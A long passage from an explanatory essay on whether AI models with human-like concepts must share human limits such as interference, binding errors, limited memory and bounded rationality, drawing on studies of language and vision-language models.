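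so *k* is likely to be left out when *i* and *j* are much more alike than either is to *k*. Many of the 66 dimensions made sense to people. One tracked whether something had to do with animals, for instance, and another whether it had a fine-grained pattern. The models' lists resembled those derived from human choices, and they also matched activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces and places. Du and colleagues describe the two kinds of representation as fundamentally similar but not identical. The model with images did better, as Xinhua (2025) reports: multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's.

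*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations from Llama 3 70B predicted about 52% of human choices in THINGS. Random guessing would predict 33%, and the ceiling is about 68% because people disagree with one another, so the model got a little over halfway from guessing to the ceiling. The human participants saw photographs, while the model had only text, so part of the remaining gap may come from details such as colour and texture that are easier to see than to read about.

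A language model can match people well on one task without having a single stable conceptual structure. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared structures estimated from feature lists, odd-one-out choices and ratings of pairs. In people, the three methods gave very similar results. Feature lists and odd-one-out choices from a language model accounted for 69% to 89% of the variance in the human structures, but the model's structures agreed with one another less than the human ones did. The study tested an early generation of models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

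The match looks weakest for typicality, the property that makes Christmas an odd example of a winter's day. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, took people's ratings from classic experiments of how well 1,049 items fit into 34 categories, such as a chair as an example of furniture. They compared these ratings with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, from more than 40 language models. Clusters of the embeddings agreed fairly well with the human categories, at about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But how close an item's embedding was to that of its category had little to do with how typical people thought the item was, with a correlation below 0.2 for most models.

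Shani and colleagues also asked how economical the categories are. They scored each way of grouping the items with

*L* = *I* + *β* × *D*

where *I* is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is, and *D* is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. The constant *β* sets the relative weight of the two and was 1 in their comparison. For eight items in two groups of four, *I* is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4, or 1 bit. The models' clusters always had a lower *L* than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep a richer and less efficient structure that helps them think flexibly.

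The method may have produced part of that difference. The clusters came from k-means, an algorithm that chooses groups to make *D* small, and the human categories have no coordinates of their own for measuring distances. Almost any grouping that people had made for other reasons would look less compact by comparison. The typicality result has a different weakness, since the embedding of a single word doesn't show how a model would answer if asked whether a penguin is a typical bird. If the finding about compression is right, however, it counts against the idea that human concepts exist to save memory, because people remember text much less well than these models do and yet have less compact categories.

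Models can also define a concept correctly and then misapply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) showed this using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. When tested on the concepts they had defined correctly, their error rates were 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them, on a scale where 1 is the error rate of random guessing. For example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

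Few people who could explain the scheme so clearly would make that mistake. The mistake is a failure of conceptual structure more than a human limit, because the definition isn't properly connected to its use. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably do better, but a test for human-like concepts has to check whether a model can use them.

### Do more human-like concepts make a model less reliable?

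If human concepts and human limits were tightly linked, making a model's concepts more human should also make it more error-prone. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They trained a model to reproduce human odd-one-out choices from THINGS. They then used it to generate human-like choices for a much larger collection of images, and trained other vision models on those choices.

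The retrained models agreed better with human similarity judgements. They also generally became more reliable: they learned new categories better from a few examples and performed better on images unlike those in their original training.

One likely reason is that human similarity judgements contain useful information. Learning only to label photographs does little to make a network place a green lizard closer to a dog than to a leaf. Training on human choices teaches it that the lizard and the dog are both animals, which helps it with unfamiliar animals. So, at least in vision, a model's concepts can become more human while it makes fewer errors. We can't draw conclusions about slowness or faulty reasoning from the experiment, because classifying images hardly tests either.

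### The "less is more" hypothesis

So far, machines without human limits still seem able to learn roughly human concepts. But some psychologists think that limits make learning easier. Elissa Newport proposed this in *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning* (1990) to explain why children end up better at a language than people who start as adults, even though adults are better at most other things. Her "less is more" hypothesis was that children benefit from taking in less at a time.

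Suppose a word has three meaningful parts and the scene it describes has three relevant features. An adult who remembers everything could match any one or more of the parts with any one or more of the features, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 possible pairings. A child who remembers one part and one feature has only one pairing to consider. Many of the child's pairings will be wrong, but the right ones will recur.

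Jeffrey Elman found apparent support in *Learning and development in neural networks: the importance of starting small* (1993). He trained a simple neural network to predict the next word in an artificial language whose sentences could contain other clauses. The network failed when it had its full memory from the start, but succeeded when Elman limited its memory to a few words at first and then gradually extended it.

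Douglas Rohde and David Plaut did not find this benefit when they trained similar networks on similar languages in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence* (1999). The networks learned well from full sentences with their full memory, and starting small often made the results worse. Fairly small changes to the simulation removed the benefit, so it is at least not a general property of neural networks.

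### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

A memory limit could help because examples alone never settle how to treat new cases. If animals differ only in whether they fly, sing and have feathers, there are eight kinds of animal and 2⁸ = 256 possible categories, since each kind can be in or out. A learner who is told which of five kinds count as a "blick" can rule out all but eight of these categories. Each kind the learner hasn't seen is in four of the eight and out of the other four, so without some preference among them, the learner can only guess.

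That preference is an inductive bias. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) defines an inductive bias as anything that influences the learner's conclusion other than the data. For example, a learner might prefer categories that depend on one property, or categories that group similar animals. An inductive bias will lead to mistakes in a world it doesn't suit, but it isn't itself a mistake.

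Griffiths argues that people need especially good inductive biases because they have little time to learn. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, and even a lifetime lasts less than a million hours. Machines can learn from far more data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens, and a person speaking at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say that many words. Griffiths therefore expects machines without human constraints to lack some of the traits we associate with human intelligence.

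That may be true of a machine that learns from scratch, but language models learn from human writing, and human inductive biases have already shaped the categories in it. A model can learn that robins and penguins are both birds without having whatever bias led people to group them together. It still needs some inductive bias of its own, but that bias doesn't have to come from a short life or a poor memory.

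### A transformer with fading memory

In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) tested whether poor memory can give a modern network a useful inductive bias. They trained a small transformer with 13.7 million parameters on 10 million words, about as many as a child hears in the first two to five years of life. More than half of the text was transcribed speech.

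A transformer normally has perfect access to every token in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. To predict the next token, it gives each earlier one a weight. Thamma and Heilbron multiplied this weight by a retention value *r* that depends on how many tokens back the earlier token is:

*r*(*d*) = 1 if *d* < *E*

*r*(*d*) = 1 − [(*d* − *E* + 1)/(*n* − *E*)]^(1/(*eα*)) if *E* ≤ *d* < *n*

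Here *d* is the distance, *n* is the length of the window, *α* controls how fast memory fades, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. *E* is the size of a buffer in which memory stays perfect, modelled on the brief sensory memory that lets people hear the last few words again in their heads. If *α* is 2, the buffer holds 10 tokens and the window holds 256, then retention falls from 1 to about 0.64 just beyond the buffer and to about 0.28 at a distance of 50.

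Without the buffer, fading memory made the network slightly worse at predicting text. The network also misspelled words, apparently because it lost track of tokens within the same word. With a buffer of 10 tokens, or about seven words, it predicted text better than a network with perfect memory. It also did better on BLiMP, a grammar test of 67,000 sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Its accuracy was 1.0 percentage point higher, and 2.3 points higher when trained on 100 million words. Most of the gain came from rules that link words fairly near each other, such as subject-verb agreement.

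The improvement in prediction was only about as large as the difference between two training runs with different random starting points. Thamma and Heilbron could detect it because they trained pairs of networks that differed only in their memory, and the benefit was consistent across pairs. They added the buffer after the first version failed, which weakens the result as a test of the original hypothesis. But they did not tune the buffer to the grammar test or the larger body of text, and the benefit appeared on both.

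They think the simplest explanation is that fading memory acts as an inductive bias towards nearby words, where most grammatical links are. A network with perfect memory has to learn this from data. It can do so with billions or trillions of tokens, so they expect the advantage of fading memory to shrink or vanish in models of commercial size. Another possibility is that forgetting the exact words forces the network to store something more abstract, but their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

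The forgetful networks were less human in another respect. People read a word more slowly when it is unexpected, much as they recognise "butter" more slowly after "dog" than after "bread". Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Thamma and Heilbron compared surprisal with the reading times of 181 people who read stories one word at a time, and with the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper articles. In both cases, fading memory made the network's predictions of reading times worse.

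Other studies found different results. De Varda and Marelli (2024) improved predictions of reading times by adding a preference for recent words to a finished model, but they chose its strength to fit those reading times. Clark and colleagues (2025) found an improvement with another type of preference, which they applied during training. Human forgetting is also more selective than the formula, which treats all words at the same distance alike. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that adding a human limit will make a machine more human overall, since the limit it tested slightly improved the network's grasp of grammar but made it a worse match to human readers.

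### Lifting a limit after learning

A network doesn't have to keep a limit that helped it learn. Fading memory affects which patterns the network picks up while its internal numbers are still changing. Once it has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, that knowledge is stored in those numbers, and forgetting the start of a sentence no longer helps.

The "less is more" hypothesis depends on something similar happening in people. Children's working memory grows as they get older, and they keep their first language. Adults still can't hold many items in mind at once, so human development shows only that people can outgrow part of the limit.

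Mita and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach with transformers. As Thamma and Heilbron describe it, they began with a severe memory limit and relaxed it during training until the network had perfect memory. The finished networks did better on a grammar test, and most of the gain appeared late, when the limit was already much weaker. The gradual change may matter because a network trained only with fading memory has had little training in using distant words, so simply switching the fading off at the end could make it worse.

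## Why representations that generalise get confused

Engineers can give a network a fading memory and remove it after training. Confusion between similar things may be harder to remove, because it may come from the same overlap between concepts that makes them useful. Someone who knows that red berries are poisonous would be wise to avoid orange ones too, and will do so more readily if their representations of red and orange are similar. But that similarity also makes them more likely to misremember a red berry as orange.

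Avoiding the orange berries is generalisation, or applying what was learned to new cases because they resemble old ones. Remembering the berry's exact colour is identification, or telling one item apart from others, however similar. In *No Coincidence, George* (first circulated in 2021 and since revised), Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that representations suited to generalisation cause interference when a mind has to keep several items apart at once. Interference is confusion between items because their representations overlap, which is a more specific problem than the fan effect, where the difficulty comes from the number of associations. Frankland and colleagues think interference explains why people can hold so few things in mind, and they expect machines that generalise as well as people to have similar limits.

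### Remembering coloured squares

In a standard test of working memory, a person briefly sees some coloured squares. The screen goes blank for about a second, the squares come back, and the person says whether a particular one has changed colour. People are almost perfect with three or four squares and quickly get worse with more. A shortage of storage is an odd explanation, since the same people can recognise thousands of pictures they have seen only once.

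The psychologist George Miller noticed in 1956 that people can repeat back about seven random digits and reliably tell apart roughly the same number of musical tones. He suspected the match was a coincidence, and the title of Frankland and colleagues' paper refers to this suspicion.

Their explanation starts with how a mind might represent the squares. Suppose there are 256 colours and 256 positions. A mind with a separate code for every combination would have to learn 65,536 codes. With one set of codes for colours and another for positions, it needs only 512, and it can represent combinations it has never seen. Codes that reuse parts in this way are compositional. But when there are two squares, the codes "red, yellow, left, right" don't show which colour was on which side.

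Psychologists call this the binding problem. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as the ability to tell which features belong to which objects when a scene contains several. People who have to judge a display quickly sometimes report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle. In an earlier draft, Frankland, Webb and Cohen attributed such errors mainly to this reuse of parts, which they called the curse of compositionality.

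The later version gives equal weight to similarity. Suppose a mind represents each colour as a string of 1,000 binary digits (bits). It could give 1,000 colours codes that all differ from one another in about 500 places, and could then recognise a colour even if noise had flipped 200 of its bits. But these codes wouldn't show which colours are alike. If the mind instead spaces the codes evenly, so that each colour's code differs from the next in a single bit, one error is enough to turn red into a slightly different red. Frankland and colleagues compare this one-bit difference with a theoretical limit of about 991 bits. A thousand binary codes can't all be that far apart, but even 500 bits is far more than one.

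A system can bind features together correctly and still retrieve the wrong item. In one simulation, Frankland and colleagues stored the two features of each item as a pair, so binding was not a source of error. The system then had to find an item from one of its features. When the codes for neighbouring features hardly overlapped, it could pick the right item out of 256, which takes 8 bits of information. As the overlap increased, the limit fell to about 3 bits, enough to pick one item out of eight, however many items there were.

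Frankland and colleagues also built a neural network whose codes reflected how finely people can distinguish colours and positions. On the coloured squares, it did almost perfectly up to three or four items and then declined, much as people do. But other theories also predict a decline, including one in which the brain has to trade the precision of each memory against the number of memories. The researchers regard that theory as compatible with theirs, so we can't tell from this result how much of the human limit comes from overlap.

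### The trade-off in numbers

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into a theorem in *Bound by semanticity*. All four people who wrote *No Coincidence, George* also co-wrote this paper, so the two are not independent.

The theorem is about a system that sees two items and then a third, called the probe. In the generalisation test, the system has to pick the item closer to the probe. In the identification test, the probe repeats one of the two items, and the system has to identify which one.

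In the simplest version, the system treats everything within a certain distance of the probe as equally similar to it, and everything farther away as not similar at all. Let *b* be the share of the space that falls within this distance. If exactly one of the two items is within it, the system picks that item. If both are, or neither is, the system guesses.

Each item has a probability *b* of being in the zone, so the probability that exactly one is there is 2*b*(1 − *b*). In that case the system is always right, and otherwise it is right half the time. This gives

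generalisation accuracy = 1/2 + *b* − *b*²

In the identification test, the matching item is always in the zone. The other item is there too with probability *b*, which forces a guess, so

identification accuracy = 1 − *b*/2

Both formulas assume that there is no noise and that no region of the space is more crowded than another. When *b* is 0.1, the system identifies items with an accuracy of 0.95, but its generalisation accuracy is only 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5. When *b* is 0.5, both accuracies are 0.75. Widening the zone further lowers both.

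With more items, more of them compete for the same zone. If the system has to choose among *n* items, then

identification accuracy = (1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*) / (*nb*)

For large *n* this is close to 1/(*nb*), so doubling the number of items halves the accuracy. Nurisso and colleagues derive a longer formula for generalisation among *n* items. The two formulas give these accuracies:

| Items | Generalisation, *b* = 0.1 | Identification, *b* = 0.1 | Generalisation, *b* = 0.5 | Identification, *b* = 0.5 |
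|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

With eight items, the wide zone is worse on both tests, because it usually contains several items and the system has to guess among them. Nurisso and colleagues point out that a narrow zone works better when a system handles many items and worse when it handles few. Even when the zone is adjusted to give the best generalisation for eight items, with *b* at about 0.17, both accuracies are only about 0.57.

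### Could more precision remove the trade-off?

The theorem assumes that the system has finite resolution, which means it can't distinguish degrees of dissimilarity beyond some distance from the probe.

Without this assumption, the trade-off disappears. Suppose similarity falls smoothly with distance *d* as exp(−*μd*), where a larger *μ* means a steeper fall, and the system chooses each item with probability proportional to its similarity to the probe. As *μ* increases without limit, both accuracies approach 1.

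If two items are at distances 1 and 2 from the probe and *μ* is 10, their similarities are about 0.000045 and 0.000000002. The first is about 22,000 times the second, so the system picks the nearer item 99.995% of the time. If background noise adds 0.001 to each similarity, the two become almost equal, and the system picks the nearer item only 51% of the time. Lowering *μ* to 1 makes similarity fall more gently with distance, which keeps both values above the noise. The system then picks the nearer item 73% of the time, but it also mistakes an item for a neighbour at distance 1 in 27% of cases.

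So the theory implies that a mind with unlimited precision could both generalise and identify perfectly, but it's less clear whether any feasible mind could come close. Frankland and colleagues discovered by accident that very little noise is enough to produce the trade-off. They had left noise out of an earlier simulation, but the trade-off appeared anyway because the computer's numerical precision was too low to distinguish very small distances. The trade-off weakened when they increased the precision. They nevertheless claim that no physically achievable precision would make a meaningful difference, and plan to publish the supporting analyses in a later version of the paper.

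That claim is more plausible for brains than for computers. In the example above, reducing the noise from 0.001 to a trillionth brings the accuracy back to 99.995%. At the same steepness, each extra unit of distance requires about 4.3 more decimal digits of precision. A brain that gained precision by averaging independent noisy neurons would need 100 times as many neurons for every extra digit, whereas a computer needs only three or four more bits.

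A computer can also store the exact position of every item. It can then find the nearest item by calculating distances and recognise a repeated one by checking whether the positions are equal, and neither method becomes less accurate as the number of items grows. Search systems already do something like this with embeddings of whole documents to find those similar to a query, and they can also fetch a particular document by its serial number. This makes retrieval reliable, although the network that computes the embeddings could still have confused two things before they were stored.

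A system that always picked the most similar item would make fewer mistakes than one that picked each item with probability proportional to its similarity. But proportional choice is a reasonable model of a transformer, whose attention heads weight earlier tokens in a comparable way.

The theorem also assumes that both tests use the same measure of similarity. A mind could instead have two memories, a broad one for generalising and a sharp one for identifying. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain has something similar: the hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes with little overlap, while the cortex gradually learns what they have in common. Frankland and colleagues accept this theory but reply that people still have to build new memories out of existing codes, which overlap. This is a good reply for a brain that has to make sense of an event before storing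 it, but it is less convincing for a machine that can keep the original image or text and return to it.

### Testing the trade-off in trained networks

Nurisso and colleagues tested whether the trade-off arises in networks that were not designed to have it. They trained a small network to compress 50 inputs through 10 internal units. When its task was to reproduce the input, identification improved but generalisation did not. When its task was to judge which of three points on a circle was nearest to a probe, both accuracies rose until they reached the theoretical boundary, after which identification improved while generalisation got worse. The network had developed a finite resolution through training, treating any two points beyond a certain distance apart as having zero similarity.

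In a larger test, they trained an image network on photographs of birds to name the species and to judge which of two birds was the closer evolutionary relative of a third. The more weight they gave to judging relatedness, the better the network became at it and the worse it became at naming species.

Three small language models also had to say which of two people was born closer to a given year. Their answers became less reliable when the given year was far from both birth years, as if they could not compare differences beyond roughly 70 or 80 years. A person could avoid this problem by subtracting the dates. The result supports the assumption of finite resolution, but it doesn't test the trade-off, because the models never had to identify anything.

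The theorem also does not fully support the argument built on it because, as Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that representations are not compositional. It covers confusing red with orange, but not mistaking a red square and a green circle for a green square and a red circle.

### Binding errors in vision-language models

The best evidence on compositional codes comes from vision-language models, language models that also take images as input. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could tell if a picture contained a target among 4 to 50 other shapes. The models were right every time when the target was a green circle among red circles. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less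 often with more. The number of shapes alone can't explain the errors, since it made no difference to the search for the green circle.

The models could reliably count up to about five objects, but their accuracy dropped sharply with six or more. People have a similar limit when they only glance at a display, though they can count far more if they have time to go through the objects one by one. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical, as we would expect if shared features cause interference.

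All four models are now several generations old. More recently, researchers have looked inside smaller models to find the cause. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in four shapes and four colours. If the model used compositional codes, its representation of a red T should partly resemble those of a green T and a red L. If it had a separate code for each combination, its representation of a red T should be equally unlike both. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional prediction and 0.63 with the other. When the model searched for a target, it directed most of its attention to shapes that shared a feature with the target.

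*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the similarity between a model's internal vectors for two concepts accounted for systematic patterns in its errors, both in visual search and in judging how alike two colours are.

These models have some ability to bind features. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that the models track objects by position, using internal labels that don't depend on the objects' appearance, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. The errors may therefore reflect an unreliable binding mechanism, which better training could improve without making the codes less compositional.

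It is less clear how far interference explains the mistakes of the strongest models. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports counting failures in a set of eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, but a failure to count can have many causes. The full title of *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests another explanation, a "readout limit". A model with this limit would represent more of the scene than it could put into its answer.

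Some vision networks summarise a whole image in one token. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* reports that this token contained less than half of the information about which features belong together. A system that relied on this token would make binding errors even if the rest of the network had represented every object correctly.

### Interference from earlier text

Text can cause interference too. People find it very hard to understand "The mouse the cat the dog bit chased hid", because they have to keep three similar nouns apart until the verbs arrive. Frankland and colleagues cite evidence that transformers also have difficulty with such sentences, even though they have access to every word.

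Wang and Sun tested a simpler case in *Unable to Forget* (2025). They gave language models a stream of updates to a set of labelled values, like a chart that records the same patient's blood pressure again and again, and then asked for the latest value under each label. The correct answers were near the end of the text, but accuracy fell steadily towards zero with the logarithm of the number of earlier updates. The models tended to give outdated values, and telling them to ignore earlier updates helped only a little.

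Psychologists call this proactive interference, and it also affects people, who may give their old phone number after getting a new one. Lost information can't explain the models' errors, because the latest values were still in the context window. An ordinary program would avoid the problem by overwriting each old value, but a transformer keeps them all, and its attention has to select the right one from many with the same label.

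Memory tests can be misleading, however. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026) examines the n-back test, in which the model has to say whether each item matches the one *n* steps earlier. A low score might mean that the model can't remember that far back, or that it has drifted into an easier comparison, such as checking only the most recent item. Researchers therefore need to look at the pattern of errors as well as the score before concluding that a model has a small working memory. Wang and Sun's results are informative because the wrong answers came from the list of old values.

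### Shared representations and multitasking

Whole tasks can also interfere with each other. Naming the colour of a shape and naming the shape itself both end in a spoken word. A network that uses the same speech representations for both tasks will mix up the words if it does them at the same time.

A network that learns several related tasks can reuse what they have in common, which makes another task of the same kind easier to learn. But the network normally performs only one of them at a time. Frankland and colleagues describe work by Musslick and others in which this kind of training severely reduced the number of tasks a network could perform at once.

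Petri, Musslick and colleagues analysed the problem mathematically in *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2021). They treated each task as a link from an input to an output. Two tasks conflict if they share a representation, or if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other. A network with three inputs and three outputs can do three tasks at once if those are the only tasks it has learned and they have nothing in common. If it has learned all nine possible tasks, it can do only one at a time, because every pair conflicts.

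In the best case, the number of tasks a network can run together grows in proportion to its size. Petri and colleagues found that under more realistic assumptions it grows more slowly, even when tasks share representations only modestly. A bigger network can still do more at once, but much of the extra capacity is wasted.

The limit may also be partly a choice. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2018) modelled a learner that chose between shared and separate representations to maximise its reward. Across a wide range of conditions it chose shared ones, because they were faster to learn and so brought rewards sooner, even though separate ones would eventually have let it do more at once.

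Unlike a person, a trained network can be copied, so an engineer can run two copies, each with all the shared representations, and give each copy one task. This takes twice as much hardware but prevents interference between the tasks. It works less well when the tasks depend on each other, because something still has to combine the results.

### Dedicated codes and chunking

People can reduce interference through practice. With enough repetition, they develop a dedicated code for a particular combination and no longer have to assemble it from shared parts. An experienced reader, for example, recognises "cat" as a unit, without working through the letters as a beginner does.

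Miller called a familiar unit, such as a digit or a word, a chunk. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits of information, so seven digits carry about 23. A common word carries about 10 bits, so seven words carry about 70. People can remember almost as many words as digits, even though each word carries more information. Frankland and colleagues interpret chunks as dedicated codes, which are different enough from one another for people to hold several at once without confusing them.

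In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, Chase and Faloon described a student and keen runner who practised remembering random digits for more than 230 hours. His limit rose from 7 digits to 79, largely because he learned to treat groups of digits as running times. He might remember 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a fast time for a mile. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, his limit fell back to about six.

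A dedicated code works only for the combination it represents, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. If objects vary in ten ways with ten possibilities for each, there are 10 billion kinds of object, and no learner could practise with all of them. A mind that relied entirely on dedicated codes would avoid interference, but it couldn't apply what it had learned to new combinations, and that ability is much of what makes human concepts useful.

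A mind can have both, though, as people do. Transformers seem to be similar. According to research that Frankland and colleagues cite, transformers tend to store frequent and stable associations in their weights, and to work out rare or changing ones from the text they are given. Interference is likely to be worst when a model works from the text, because it has to combine existing parts in new ways.

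### One item at a time

The other way to avoid interference is to handle items one by one. When *n* is 1, the formula for identification gives an accuracy of 1 for any *b*, because no other item is competing for the zone. A mind that works serially can therefore have representations of any breadth and overlap without interference. People do this when they move their attention from one object to the next in a crowded scene, though this takes longer.

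Haputhanthri and colleagues tested the same remedy in vision-language models. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point at each object in turn, by writing down its coordinates, colour and shape, before answering, and another version to answer directly. The training pictures for visual search contained a single target, and both versions learned to find it almost perfectly. But when the test pictures contained several copies of the target, which should have made the task easier, only the version that pointed still did well. The direct version had apparently learned a shortcut that fitted the training pictures.

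They found a similar difference in counting. After training on pictures with at most 10 objects, the model that pointed could count 11 to 15 objects, while the direct version's accuracy dropped to zero. The zero exaggerates the role of interference, because the direct version never had to give an answer above 10 in training. The pointing version numbered the objects as it went, so it only had to continue the list and report the last number.

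Other results support the interference explanation more directly. After training, the pointing model attended much less to shapes that resembled the target. In Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point, internal attention moved from object to object as the model wrote their coordinates. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with that of a later object in the sequence, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between.

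The model that pointed kept its compositional codes. It still represented a red T as similar to a green T, but it made far fewer mistakes because it dealt with them separately. This is evidence that human-like representations do not have to lead to binding errors, though it does not show that a model can have those representations without being slow.

The demonstration was limited to models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, which learned to point from examples that a program had generated for each task. Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that this would be feasible for a broad range of tasks. In photographs of real scenes, both versions had trouble even with numbers of objects they had seen in training. The accuracy of a list also depends on the model finding each object exactly once and stopping when none are left.

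Leading models now often write out intermediate steps without this kind of training, which makes their capacity for parallel processing hard to measure. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tests how reliably GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash report sets of objects in images. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6.1 did some reasoning in most cases, and Gemini did so in about 99% of the tasks that required clicking on part of a screen.

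## Limited time and computing power

Handling items one at a time prevents interference, but it takes longer, and no finite mind has unlimited time. An ideally rational mind would have to notice every contradiction among its beliefs and weigh every option before each decision. Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that no organism has the information or computing power for this, and that economists should study the kind of rationality real organisms can achieve. His idea became known as bounded rationality. Someone selling a house, for example, can't compare all the offers they might ever receive, but they can set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, a strategy Simon later called satisficing.

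If every finite mind has to compromise like this, a machine with human concepts will have limits too. But its limits might be much milder than ours, or lead to quite different mistakes.

### The cost of checking beliefs

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated how long it would take to check a set of beliefs for contradictions. The simplest method is a truth table, which has one line for each way the propositions in those beliefs could be true or false. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes them all true. Three independent propositions give eight lines, and each extra proposition doubles that, so *n* propositions give 2ⁿ lines.

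Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines, and the table for 138 propositions has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. By Cherniak's rough estimate, an adult mind holds about three million elements, including words, facts, personal memories and perceptual patterns.

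The calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because a truth table is the crudest method. Programs called SAT solvers often check formulas with many thousands of propositions, since one contradiction can rule out a huge number of lines of the table at once. But nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Logic that includes "all" and "some" is harder still, because no machine can settle every case in it. The objection that Turing answered in 1947 was based on the fact that such systems exist.

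Cherniak concluded that a program for the whole human mind would have to be "quick-and-dirty", meaning fast enough to use but formally incorrect or incomplete. An incomplete program, like Turing's machines, could avoid error by leaving some questions unanswered.

### Why approximation isn't enough

Many psychologists model thinking as Bayesian inference, in which a mind updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives. They accept that exact inference would take too long, and suggest that the brain approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) replied in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation alone doesn't make Bayesian inference manageable.

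Their example is the search for the most probable explanation. The mind has some observations, a set of hypotheses and knowledge of how these depend on one another. It has to mark each hypothesis true or false so that the combination is as probable as possible. A doctor considering 30 conditions, any number of which the patient may have, faces 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion.

This problem is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every large case, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is at least *q*, for any *q* between 0 and 1. Random sampling doesn't help in general either. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) notes that computing the probability of a single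 hypothesis is intractable both exactly and by sampling.

Yet approximate methods often work well in practice. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that they do so only on problems with a helpful structure. Suppose the 30 conditions form a chain, in which each one directly affects only the next. For each condition, the doctor needs to remember only the best explanation so far in which the patient has it and the best in which the patient doesn't. Extending both to the next condition takes four calculations, so the whole chain takes 29 × 4, or 116. This gives the exact answer, because in a chain the explanations the doctor discards could not have led to a better one.

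More generally, the problem is manageable when the network of dependencies is not too tangled. A mind can therefore be fast and exact in some domains, but no known method would make it fast and accurate in all of them.

### Necessary shortcuts and human shortcuts

These results show that a finite mind needs shortcuts for some problems, but not that it needs the ones humans use. Several shortcuts would save work on the doctor's 30 conditions, and each leads to different errors. One program might ignore rare diseases, and so miss them. Another might assume that nobody has more than two conditions at once, which leaves only 1 + 30 + 435 = 466 combinations but misdiagnoses patients with three or more. A human doctor might start with a disease they saw last week, because it comes to mind easily, and so diagnose it too often.

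The mathematics doesn't favour any one of these shortcuts or show how often a mind must fail. NP-hardness is about the worst cases, which a mind might rarely meet. Like Turing's proof about machine *M*, these results apply even to a program without concepts.

A better argument for a link is that concepts are themselves shortcuts. The concept of a typical winter's day lets someone pack a coat without checking the forecast, but relying on it leads to a mistake if the day turns out to be warm. Someone who has that concept can still read the forecast, however. People often rely on the typical case because checking the particular one takes time, and a mind with more time could check more often without changing its concept of winter.

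### Choosing how long to think

Resource rationality makes this trade-off precise. In the version that Griffiths gives, a mind should choose the procedure *c* with the highest value of

*E*[benefit of the action it leads to] − cost(*c*)

where *E* is the expected value and the cost covers time and effort. Griffiths uses the formula to resolve what he calls a paradox. People disappoint psychologists, who see them making irrational errors, but they impress computer scientists, who know how hard it is to build a machine that can handle so many kinds of problem. Both reactions make sense if people have little computing power and use it well.

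Suppose a mind has to choose between two answers, and the right one is worth 1 point. It can draw samples, such as remembered cases or quick impressions, and go with the majority. Each sample independently points to the right answer with probability 0.7. With three samples, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

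More samples make the majority more reliable, but whether they are worth drawing depends on what they cost.

| Samples | Correct | Value if each sample costs 0.05 | Value if each sample costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
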